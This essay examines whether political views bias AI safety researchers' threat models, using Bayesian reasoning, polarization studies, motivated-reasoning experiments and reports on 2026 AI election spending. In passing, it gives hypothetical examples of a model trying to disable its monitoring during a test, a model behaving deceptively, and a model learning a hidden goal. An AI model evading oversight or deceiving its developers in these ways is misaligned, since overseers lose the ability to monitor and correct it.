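# Do AI Safety Researchers' Political Views Distort Their Threat Models?

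## What a threat model is and why researchers' politics are in question

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers study how AI systems go wrong, build tests and safeguards, and advise companies and governments. They disagree with one another, and with people outside the field, about how large the danger is and what to do about it. Some of these disagreements resemble political ones about markets and the state, and people on each side have accused the other of letting its politics shape what it presents as technical analysis.

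That analysis usually takes the form of a threat model, a term from computer security. It describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and how likely each step is. A simple threat model for AI might have five steps. A developer trains a model with a dangerous flaw, such as a tendency to pursue goals nobody intended. The developer's tests miss the flaw. Competition pushes the company to release the model without further checks. No regulator intervenes, and harm follows. If each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, multiplying the five gives the probability of the whole chain.

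The figures below are invented, but they show where politics could enter.

| Step | What it mostly concerns | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous flaw | Machines | 20% | 20% |
| Tests miss it | Machines, and what the company spends on testing | 50% | 50% |
| Competition pushes release | Companies | 90% | 30% |
| No regulator intervenes | States | 90% | 30% |
| Harm follows | Machines, and the people who use them or defend against them | 50% | 50% |
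| Whole chain | | about 4% | about 0.45% |

A and B agree on every technical question, but A's total is nine times B's, entirely because they expect different things of companies and governments. People tend to hold such expectations, called political priors, before they look at any AI system, and the expectations tend to go with a political outlook. Having a political prior is different from distorting the evidence, which means weighing it wrongly because of what one wants to be true or which side one belongs to.

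It is hard to say whether a given political outlook should raise or lower the total. Someone on the left may expect companies to cut corners, which raises the third probability, but may also expect a properly funded regulator to catch them, which lowers the fourth. A libertarian may do the opposite, trusting lawsuits and reputation to keep firms careful while expecting regulators to be slow or beholden to the firms they oversee. The two could arrive at the same total, so nobody can infer a researcher's politics from that number. A nationalist conservative may care more about a different chain, in which a rival country builds the dangerous system first because the conservative's own country slowed down. In other chains, a government causes the harm by using AI to control its own citizens.

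Politics could also affect the first two steps. A researcher who dislikes AI companies might be quicker to read an ambiguous test result as evidence of a flaw, and an enthusiast might be quicker to explain it away. This would be more worrying, because people's views about markets give them little reason to believe anything in particular about what a neural network has learned.

### Who disagrees, and about what

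The evidence comes from three groups that are easy to confuse: AI safety researchers, AI researchers in general, and forecasters. A finding about one group may not hold for the others. Safety researchers are a small part of the wider group of AI researchers, most of whom work on other things, such as computer vision or applications in medicine. Forecasters estimate the probability of future events, often with no background in AI, and others can score their past predictions.

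Findings about AI researchers in general may not hold for safety researchers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers to answer questions in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. This is good evidence that existential risk was not the leading worry of most AI researchers who answered, though fewer than one in twelve of those invited began the survey. We can infer little from it about how likely they thought extinction was, since a person can give it a 5% chance and still worry more about jobs. The 3% also leaves out malicious use (10.6%) and alignment and control (4.0%), which the coders counted as separate worries and which safety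 researchers also work on. The survey cannot show whether safety researchers are unusual, or why, because O'Donovan and colleagues compared respondents by gender, employer and several attitudes, but not by whether they worked on safety.

Four matters are in dispute. The size of the risk is the closest to a factual question, and corresponds to the bottom line of the table. Regulation concerns the fourth step, but a view on it also depends on what a rule would cost and who would bear the cost. Trust in companies bears on the second and third steps, because it concerns whether a firm tests honestly and whether it would hold back a product it doubted. The last is open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. Open release lets outsiders inspect a model and keeps a few firms from controlling it, but a developer who later finds a flaw cannot recall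 every copy.

Researchers who agree on one of the four may disagree on the others. In a public debate on whether AI threatens human existence, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell both argued that it does not. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, an essay about that debate, points out that their reasons were very different, and that LeCun was optimistic about what the technology can do for people. *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) likewise treats the usual picture of two hostile camps, one for AI ethics and one for alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), as a caricature. Comparing the politics of "worried" and "unworried" researchers therefore means averaging over people who may have reached the same conclusion for different reasons.

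### The accusations

Some critics say AI safety favours speculative harms over present ones. O'Donovan and colleagues write that the field has put existential and long-term risks ahead of more immediate harms that fall unequally on different people. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* questions why anyone should listen to rich futurists who discount climate change because they are already planning for Mars. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a cluster of philosophies that includes transhumanism and longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. An essay in Prospect draws on their work and traces both the fear of AI catastrophe and the drive to build AI faster to this cluster.

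This is mainly a charge about priorities. A researcher might work on extinction out of concern for people not yet born and still estimate the probability of every step correctly. It becomes a charge of distortion only if the researcher's attachment to extinction risk has inflated those estimates. The same test applies to the critics, since a strong concern with inequality could lead someone to overrate present harms or dismiss future ones. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it, and most participants in this argument have at least one such stake.

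From the right and from parts of the technology industry comes the charge that the warnings serve the companies issuing them. The columnist Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, accuses Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of amplifying fear in order to rig the industry's rules in its own favour. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports a similar view from Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who suggested that the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was "orchestrated". There are real ties behind the suspicion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Anthropic took early investment from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, and Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing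 AI alarm bells*, reports that the company's allies fund organisations which publish warnings about AI. (Sacks has a stake too: the Inquirer adds that he had launched an AI super PAC of his own.)

According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to SB 1047, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed this 2024 California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after legislators took account of its comments. This is evidence against the broad charge that safety rules are mainly a device for protecting large companies, because one would then expect most of those companies to want them. It is much weaker evidence against a narrow charge about Anthropic alone, and neither charge applies to safety researchers who work for no company.

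Another version of the charge is that the motive is a political programme rather than market share. Its usual target is effective altruism, a movement that uses reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many of whose members work on AI safety. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo in which a political adviser to President Trump wrote that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline". It also reports that the White House and its allies think Anthropic employs too many liberals and Democrats. A libertarian would suspect instead that people who already want a stronger state tend to find dangers that only a stronger state can meet. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left, which gives these suspicions some basis. But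 effective altruists and AI safety researchers only partly overlap, and a group's political lean does not show that its members reason badly. Hostility to the movement also crosses party lines. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor with money in an AI company who called the movement's claims about AI safety "bullshit".

People who dismiss the risk are accused, in turn, of doing so for profit or because they dislike regulation as such. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a small group of companies, executives and investors is spending on elections to secure policies it will profit from. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic among the companies buying influence, so its charge covers money spent for stricter rules as well as against them. Forlini reports that opponents of regulation, Trump among them, attack effective altruism to discredit public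 anxiety about AI before it turns into law. According to Forlini, the administration's reasons include fear of losing ground to China and fear for a stock market that AI shares have lifted. Those are reasons to dislike a slowdown, but they have no bearing on whether a given model has a flaw. Anyone who lowers an estimate of the risk because a slowdown would be expensive makes the same mistake that critics attribute to the safety side.

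Several of these accusations are about bad faith. Calling a resignation orchestrated alleges deception, and people who deceive others may still have an accurate private estimate of the risk. Distortion concerns people who mean what they say, and the essay in Prospect grants that the doomers and the accelerationists are both sincere. Motives also prove less than the accusers suppose. A company that stands to gain from a warning might issue it whether or not it was true, which is a reason to give the warning little weight and look at the evidence behind it.

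### Factions and money in 2026

These quarrels were once mostly a matter for blogs and conference panels. In 2026 they became part of an American election. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorts the people shaping US policy on AI into six groups:

- The Tech Right holds that AI will bring abundance and that regulation entrenches established firms and helps China.
- AI Safety wants binding rules on the leading developers because advanced AI could be catastrophic.
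- AI Populists object mainly to who controls the technology.
- MAGA Populists distrust large technology companies and, as voters, turned against data centres.
- AI Ethics has influence but spent nothing on candidates.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills.

The money went mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Gage puts their spending on AI at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the Tech Right and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups combined. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million, based on a different tracker. Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million is larger because it counts donations to political groups, including money those groups had not spent on races.

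Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry side, gets money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main opponent, Public First, gets money from Anthropic, which by Gage's count gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) quotes the independent researcher Molly White, who thinks the contest mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. The two networks are closer on policy than the sums suggest. According to CNBC, both accept some safeguards and differ most over whether a single federal standard should override state laws. The split doesn't follow party lines either. Both networks fund Democrats and Republicans, and Public First's nonprofit arm announced a $15 million project to win conservatives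 over to AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individuals had spent $48 million by mid-October. The donors included the researchers Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood, a safety research organisation. Some people who work on AI therefore also act politically on it, but the donations don't show whether their politics shaped their view of the danger. A researcher would have good reason to give money to candidates who favour regulation whether technical arguments or politics had convinced them of the danger. Donors told Curi that party was not their main motive, and that they feared industry money would frighten candidates into silence. This fits the explanation that technical arguments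 convinced them, though people are not always good judges of their own motives.

It is doubtful that any of this moved many votes. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. But the winners will write or block AI laws, and safety researchers' threat models are among the main arguments for having such laws. If politics has distorted those models, legislators may be misjudging the size or kind of danger they are regulating. If officials wrongly come to believe that the models are distorted, they will have an excuse to ignore sound warnings.

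### A question that evidence could answer

Two researchers may have the same evidence and technical knowledge but different politics. Do they give different probabilities to the same step of the same threat model, and does each change their estimates more in response to new evidence when they welcome its conclusion? These questions are better than "Are AI safety researchers biased?", which is too vague to test.

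If politics only shapes starting assumptions, two researchers with different politics should disagree mainly about the steps in a threat model that involve companies and states. They should disagree less as they come to agree on how firms and regulators have behaved in the past, and a new test result on an AI model should shift both their views by amounts that their starting assumptions can explain. If politics distorts judgement, they should also disagree about the technical steps, where political outlook should have little bearing, and each should hold unwelcome results to a higher standard than welcome ones of the same quality. In either case, the pattern should appear among left-wing, right-wing and libertarian researchers, and among people who play down the risk as well as those who warn of it. A study of only those who warn of the risk could not show whether they differ from other researchers.

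## How a political prior differs from a distortion

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how new evidence should change a belief, makes it possible to tell an honest difference in starting assumptions from a mistake in weighing evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, since the claim has three chances in ten of being true and seven of being false. The evidence enters as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

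odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

In this example, which uses invented figures, three people judge the claim that a certain company would release a model that had failed a safety test. Ruth expects companies to cut corners and gives the claim 30%. Omar thinks lawsuits and lost customers keep firms careful and gives it 5%. Ruth and Omar then learn that the company once launched a product before finishing its own security review. They agree that 40% of companies that would release a failed model have something like this in their past, compared with 10% of companies that would not, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Ines also starts at 30%, but she admires the company and does not want the claim to be true. She treats the early launch as worthless evidence, which means using a likelihood ratio of 1.

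| | Before | Odds before | Likelihood ratio used | Odds after | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30% | 3 to 7 | 4 | 12 to 7 | about 63% |
| Omar | 5% | 1 to 19 | 4 | 4 to 19 | about 17% |
| Ines | 30% | 3 to 7 | 1 | 3 to 7 | 30% |

Ruth and Omar still disagree, and neither has reasoned badly. Ruth's odds are still about eight times Omar's, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from 25 to 46 percentage points, so a researcher who surveyed them before and after the news might report that it had polarized them. Three more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would raise Ruth's probability to about 99% and Omar's to about 93%.

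Ines has distorted the evidence, but someone who saw only the three final answers might take her for the moderate, because hers lies between the other two. Distortion can also push an estimate up. If a critic of the company started at 30% and gave the early launch a likelihood ratio of 20 because the news was so welcome, the critic would end at about 90%.

### Where politics can enter

Ruth's and Omar's politics entered through their priors, which is the easiest kind of political influence to defend. It can still be criticized, because a prior usually comes from earlier evidence, which a person may have weighed badly. If Omar reached 5% by dismissing every past scandal, that mistake still affects his conclusion today, even though he uses Bayes' rule correctly.

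Political views can also shape a threat model through what a researcher chooses to read. A researcher who follows trade unions' reports will know of more corporate misconduct than one who follows the business press, and each may reason properly from what they know. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly imagines someone who hears about a man called Leopold from only one informant, who passes on everything bad about him and withholds everything good. The listener can reasonably think ill of Leopold until they learn about the filtering, but must then correct for it. Researchers who pick their own sources have less excuse than this listener, because they can tell which way their reading leans.

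Politics also affects whom people trust. If someone would have issued a warning whether or not it was true, the warning provides almost no evidence that it is true. Researchers can reasonably discount such a source as long as they apply the same discount to sources on their own side with similar stakes.

Ines went wrong in reading the evidence itself. Kelly distinguishes two responses to unwelcome evidence. Some people reject it on the grounds that its conclusion is false, so it must contain a flaw somewhere. That is plainly unreasonable, because what they believe then depends on which evidence they happened to meet first. If two equally reliable experts contradicted each other, they would side with whichever they had consulted first. Other people examine unwelcome evidence more closely than they would examine welcome evidence, and find a real flaw. For example, a sceptic about AI risk might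 scrutinise a paper on deceptive behaviour in a model and discover that the experimenters had in effect told the model to deceive, which is a flaw whatever the sceptic's reason for looking.

Even so, someone who does this for years will know the weaknesses of every study that opposes their view and few weaknesses of the studies that support it. Kelly thinks such people can be reasonable while unaware of the pattern, but that anyone who learns of it should become less confident in the beliefs it favoured. That seems right, and it applies to most people who have argued about AI for long.

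The two remaining routes need not involve a wrong probability. One is the choice of which harms to model. A researcher who models threats from reckless companies but never from governments that use AI against their own citizens may get every step right and still give readers a one-sided view of the risks. The other is the standard of proof. Someone who worries more about missing a danger may think Omar's 17% is enough to justify a new rule, while someone who worries more about needless restrictions may think it is too low. This difference in values becomes a distortion only if people change their probability estimate to avoid an action they dislike.

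### How the same evidence can drive honest people apart

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows when two people who see the same evidence and reason well can still move in opposite directions. People who agree on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, and how probable it is if the claim is false, share a likelihood ratio and must move the same way. They can diverge if the evidence also depends on a third factor about which they disagree. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so Alice concludes that Smith is the better player and Bob concludes that Jones is.

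The third factor can be trust in researchers. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not, and each side became more convinced of its view. Jern and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve wishful thinking. Suppose that studies usually find the truth when the experts' consensus is correct, but do no better than a coin toss when it is wrong, because researchers' bias then pulls against the facts. A split between two studies is then evidence that the consensus is wrong. Now suppose Alice thinks the death penalty deters crime but that most experts disagree, while Bob thinks it doesn't but that most experts say it does. Each will treat the split as evidence for their own view. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, Alice's confidence that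 the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to about 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%. Two AI researchers could respond in the same way to conflicting evaluations of a model if one thought that industry money had captured the field and the other thought that safety donors had.

Another of their cases is even closer to AI. Plous (1991) had supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became surer that nuclear power was safe, and opponents surer that it was dangerous. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns even in a safe plant, so the containment reassured them, while opponents may have thought that a safe plant would not break down. When a model tries to disable its monitoring during a test and the safeguards stop it, researchers could disagree in the same way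 without anyone distorting the evidence.

Jern and colleagues generated situations with a suitable third factor at random, and rational people's beliefs moved further apart in between 5% and 12% of them, so this doesn't require unusual assumptions. But they do not claim that participants in the older experiments reasoned this way, and their own experiment offers only qualified support. They showed 417 people a chart of how common four diseases were, asked for a diagnosis, and then supplied two conflicting test results. For some participants, the chart made it rational to become more certain of the diagnosis. When the experimenters pointed out that the tests could not both be accurate, 43% of this group did become more certain, compared with 22% of a group for whom the rational response was to keep the same level of certainty. Without that reminder, the most common response was to become less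 certain, which was a mistake. The experiment could show that people sometimes move apart for good reasons, but not whether partisans do, because the diseases were fictitious and had nothing to do with politics.

More evidence doesn't always resolve a disagreement either. Ruth and Omar's views converge because they agree on every likelihood ratio. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that without this agreement, even ideally rational people who share an endless supply of evidence may move further apart.

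This defence has limits, though. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, points out that under standard Bayesian assumptions nobody can expect their own opinion to move in a particular direction. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 70% chance of landing heads, so the overall chance of heads is 60%. If it lands heads, the probability that it is fair falls to about 42%, and if it lands tails, that probability rises to 62.5%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is still 50%. Yet people can often predict how their politics will change. Someone with no political opinions who is about to enter a liberal university can guess that they will probably come out more liberal. If they thought the evidence they would find there justified the change, they should already have changed their mind.

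In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst proposes that people can rationally move apart when it is hard to know how to interpret the evidence. Suppose people are given a word puzzle with missing letters. Those who find a word that fits know that there is one. Those who don't can't tell whether no word fits or they have missed it, so they should lower their confidence only a little. On average, then, confidence that a word exists goes up. To test this, Dorst gave one group a solvable puzzle when a coin landed heads and an unsolvable one when it landed tails, and did the reverse for a second group. After trying the puzzles, the first group put the chance of heads at 57.7% on average and the second at 36.3%. Groups who instead saw marbles drawn from urns, where the evidence was lopsided but easy to interpret, moved apart much less.

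Looking for the flaw in an argument is like looking for the missing word in a puzzle. Training in economics might help people spot flaws in a case for regulation, and training in computer security might help them spot flaws in a company's assurances. Each group's views could then shift in a predictable direction while its members became better at part of the task. It is uncertain whether this explains much real polarization, because political arguments differ from word puzzles in many ways and people care more about the outcome. But the possibility means that a predictable shift is a reason to suspect distortion and doesn't prove it.

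### From "their views fit their politics" to "their views are biased"

Some of the accusations traded over AI safety rest on a single argument: people's views correlate with their politics, so the views are biased. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Researchers' estimates of AI risk correlate with their politics.
2. They correlate because politics influenced the estimates.
3. Researchers' politics has no bearing on whether the estimates are true.
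4. An estimate is biased if something with no bearing on its truth influenced it.

Surveys can test the first premise, but the second doesn't follow from it, because a correlation between political views and beliefs about AI risk can have other explanations. Someone convinced that AI is dangerous may come to favour regulation and change their vote, in which case their view of AI shaped their politics. Living in San Francisco could expose a person both to liberal politics and to arguments about AI risk. A correlation can also result from who joined the field or who answered the survey.

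The third premise is false for some steps of a threat model. A libertarian's low opinion of regulators may be based on real regulatory failures, and a socialist's low opinion of firms may be based on real corporate misconduct. Both kinds of evidence are relevant to the steps that involve companies and states. The premise is plausible for the technical steps.

Philosophers have argued mostly about the fourth. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, starts from the taunt "you just believe that because you are a liberal" and from a worry of the philosopher G. A. Cohen. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements true by their meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, while Harvard students tended to reject it, although both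 groups knew the same arguments. But if every such influence made a belief irrational, few beliefs would be rational. The philosopher Roger White observes that he would not know the year of David Hume's birth if he had never studied philosophy. His education has no bearing on when Hume was born, yet his belief is sound.

So the fourth premise is too strong. Vavova proposes the narrower principle that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, where "independent" means setting aside the belief itself and the arguments for it. In one of her thought experiments, people read data suggesting that pets help chronically ill elderly patients. They then learn that the experimenters used hidden images to push half of them towards a particular reading of the data. A participant can't reasonably conclude that they weren't misled on the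 grounds that pets do help.

On Vavova's principle, a correlation between politics and risk estimates might give researchers reason to doubt their own estimates. Suppose left-wing and right-wing researchers were equally competent, had read the same papers, and still disagreed about a purely technical step. At least one group would probably have made a mistake, and neither could assume it was the other, so both would have the same reason for doubt. Some philosophers would say that both groups could be rational, because the same evidence can support more than one opinion. Vavova answers that people can still fall short of their own standards, and that an irrelevant influence may be a sign that they have.

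Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, gives the accuser a stronger argument. His examples include a billionaire who concludes that income tax is theft, and a socialist politician with close ties to trade unions who concludes that protecting American jobs from imports also helps the world's poor. When a belief suits its holder this well, that is some evidence of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by how welcome the conclusion is instead of how well the evidence supports it. Evidence of motivated reasoning is also some evidence that the belief is irrational, so Worsnip argues that the holder should be less sure of it.

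White objects that a correlation between people's opinions and their backgrounds adds nothing to the fact that they disagree, which would be just as troubling if opinions were scattered at random. Worsnip replies that the correlation makes it more likely that motivated reasoning produced the opinions on both sides. Ronald Dworkin went further than White, arguing that if the evidence really does support a belief, the believer may count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova answers that someone who learns that a hypnotist planted a belief in them should surely doubt it, even if it is well supported. Worsnip counts Avnur and Scott-Kakures among the philosophers who likewise think that evidence of one's own irrationality should lower one's confidence in the belief itself. Vavova and these philosophers seem to have the stronger argument.

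It is less clear which beliefs about AI are convenient. The belief that AI could kill us is unwelcome, but a researcher who has built a career on the danger may find it painful to stop believing in it. An opponent of regulation who thinks the danger is negligible does not have to choose between safety and economic freedom. Worsnip makes the same point about people who oppose large government programmes and deny climate change. In any case, his argument supports only some loss of confidence and does not justify ignoring the researcher's evidence.

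### Signs that could tell the two apart

Because a final estimate reveals so little, it is more useful to look at how people handle evidence. Psychologists have run many experiments in which people rate the quality of studies that are identical except for their conclusions. But some difference in ratings is rational. Suppose a study is as likely to be sound as worthless, that sound studies reach the right answer nine times in ten, and that worthless ones do so half the time. Someone who is 80% sure of a claim should then put the chance that the study is sound at about 60% if it supports the claim and 34% if it contradicts it. This involves no wishful thinking, and Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that people may reasonably trust studies that fit beliefs they already have good grounds to hold. A better test compares people with the same prior but different hopes, such as Ruth and Ines. If Ines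 rates the unwelcome version lower than Ruth does, their priors can't explain the difference.

Failure to update is another sign of distortion. One instance proves little, since Ines might have had good reason to distrust the report of the early launch. A belief that grows stronger whatever happens is better evidence. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red after every spin, whatever colour comes up, and they point out that no consistent use of probability allows this. An AI safety researcher would make the same mistake by becoming more worried when a model failed a safety test and also when it passed, on the grounds that it must have been hiding something. So would a sceptic who took a pass as proof of safety and a failure as proof that the test was contrived. If a failure should raise an estimate of the risk, a pass must lower it, though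 perhaps only slightly when most dangerous models would pass too. Asking researchers to state before a test how far each result would move them would make it much harder to invent an excuse afterwards.

Forecasts can reveal distortion once their outcomes are known. A libertarian who keeps overestimating the damage done by new rules, or a progressive who keeps overestimating how often companies break their safety promises, is erring in the direction of their politics. An honest but mistaken prior would produce the same errors at first, but they should shrink as outcomes come in. A lean that persists after the forecaster has seen many results therefore suggests distortion. This method works for questions about companies, laws and test scores over the next few years. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction this way, and a good record on short-term questions is only indirect evidence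 about how well someone forecasts extinction.

The last sign is a cluster of beliefs that have no logical connection. Dorst imagines Nathan, who is about to take up politics and is undecided on whether abortion is wrong and whether guns increase safety. Nathan sees no link between the two claims, so he gives a 50% chance that they are either both true or both false. But he knows that most people who take up politics end up accepting both or rejecting both. Suppose he thinks there is at least a 40% chance that he will become at least 70% sure that both are true, and the same chance that he will become at least 70% sure that both are false. Then he should expect his 50% estimate to rise to at least 56%, but standard Bayesian reasoning forbids him from expecting his own estimate to rise. Worsnip makes a related point about judges whose readings of the law keep matching their politics. Any one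 match could be a coincidence, but a long run of them is hard to explain that way.

However, people can easily read too much into clusters of beliefs. Dorst thinks that evidence that is hard to interpret could make even these shifts rational, and beliefs that look unconnected sometimes share a premise. Views on regulation, open weights and the honesty of AI companies may be correlated because all three depend on how firms behave. A correlation between researchers' views on abortion and how likely they thought a model was to learn a hidden goal would be much harder to explain without distortion, especially among researchers who had read the same experiments.

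## Motivated reasoning in experiments and in other expert fields

In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper tested whether people judge a study's methods by its conclusion. They recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against it, and had each read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Half the students read that the before-and-after comparison had found a deterrent effect and the neighbouring-state comparison had not. For the other half, the experimenters swapped the results. Students on both sides thought the study they agreed with was better conducted and more convincing, whichever method it used.

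Later work supports this finding about ratings better than the finding that each side became more convinced of its view. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies with essays on two controversial issues, and people again judged the evidence in their own side's favour. On capital punishment, people also reported that their views had become more extreme. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 follow-up, distinguished people who moved from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who started with no view and formed a moderate one. Only the first change is polarization, and it did occur, but infrequently. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) helped explain how the biased ratings arise. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, made more attempts to refute them, and judged them weaker.

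If people reject unwelcome evidence by looking harder for flaws, those who are good at finding flaws might be the most biased. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They showed some of their 1,111 American participants a table like this one and asked whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had made crime go up or down:

| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
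|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and in 84% of those without one, so the table links the ban to more crime, although someone who notices only the large number 223 may conclude that the ban worked. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, or presented as results for a skin cream. People who were good at arithmetic interpreted the skin cream results correctly more often. For the handgun ban, accuracy also depended on whether the correct answer fitted their politics. Among highly numerate people, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics clashed with it. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, doing the harder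 calculation when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

The evidence that numerical skill makes motivated reasoning worse is now weak. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the test on a much better sample, a large US probability sample, and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Their result removes a reason to worry that technical people, including nearly everyone in AI safety, are especially prone to bias, but it doesn't show that numerical skill protects anyone.

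### Wishes and prior beliefs

All these experiments randomly assigned the results people saw, but not their politics. So people may have doubted unwelcome results because of their prior beliefs, which can be reasonable, rather than because of their wishes. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that much of what researchers have called motivated reasoning could come from people who are trying to be accurate but start with different beliefs or trust different sources. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) similarly argue in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* that the usual experiment cannot separate the effect of a person's politics from the effect of the beliefs that go with it.

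Experiments can separate the effect of a motive from that of earlier beliefs by assigning the motive at random. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) did this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. They gave people the documents from a lawsuit over a road accident, randomly assigned each person to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side, and paid them for accurately predicting what the judge would award. Those on the plaintiff's side predicted larger awards. The gap was much smaller when people learned their side only after reading the documents, so a good part of the bias came from how they read them. However, the experiment concerns self-interest, and researchers can't randomly assign people a political outlook.

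In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) studied political motives without assigning them. He asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions on nine politicized topics, such as crime, immigration and gun laws. Each participant gave the figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Thaler then sent them a message stating that the true answer was above, or below, their figure. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants did not know which had sent it and estimated how likely it was to be True News.

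Suppose Ana guesses that a gun law prevented 50 homicides, and she receives a message saying that the true number is higher. She believes there is a 50% chance that the number is higher, in which case True News would send this message, and a 50% chance that it is lower, in which case Fake News would send it. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message should not change her trust in the source. Thaler fits each message to the person's own guess, so the same is true for someone who thinks the law prevented no homicides, and differences in prior beliefs cancel out.

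Thaler writes the idea as an equation. In words:

log odds that the source is True News, after the message = log odds before + log of the likelihood ratio + φ × (how much more the person wants the message to be true than false)

The symbol φ stands for a person's susceptibility to motivated reasoning, which is zero for someone who follows Bayes' rule. The log of the likelihood ratio is zero in this experiment, so if people trust welcome messages more than unwelcome ones, the difference must come from the last term.

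On average, participants rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be True News than messages that suited the other party (standard error 0.6 points). Their trust in messages on three neutral topics fell between these two levels. The effect was significant on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Participants even trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected those mistakes. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and an analysis fixed in advance, and got the same result.

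This is the best evidence here that political motives distort judgement, but the distortion is modest. If people would otherwise think the two sources equally likely, a 9-point gap around 50% means they treat a welcome message as if it had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 instead of 1. Ines, in the earlier example, was wrong by a factor of four. But ten pieces of evidence, each tilted by a factor of 1.2 in the same direction, would multiply someone's odds by about six. It is uncertain whether distortions accumulate like this in practice, because Thaler measured reactions to single messages, and his participants were ordinary people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had no professional reason to get the answer right.

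### Whether expertise protects people

The most encouraging evidence about experts comes from judges. For *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave two problems of statutory interpretation to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one, participants decided whether people who had left water containers in a desert had broken a law against littering. The experimenters varied whom the water was meant for, which changed the politics of the case but not the legal question. Members of the public tended to interpret the law in line with their cultural values, and the students were only modestly less biased. The judges and lawyers did not show this bias.

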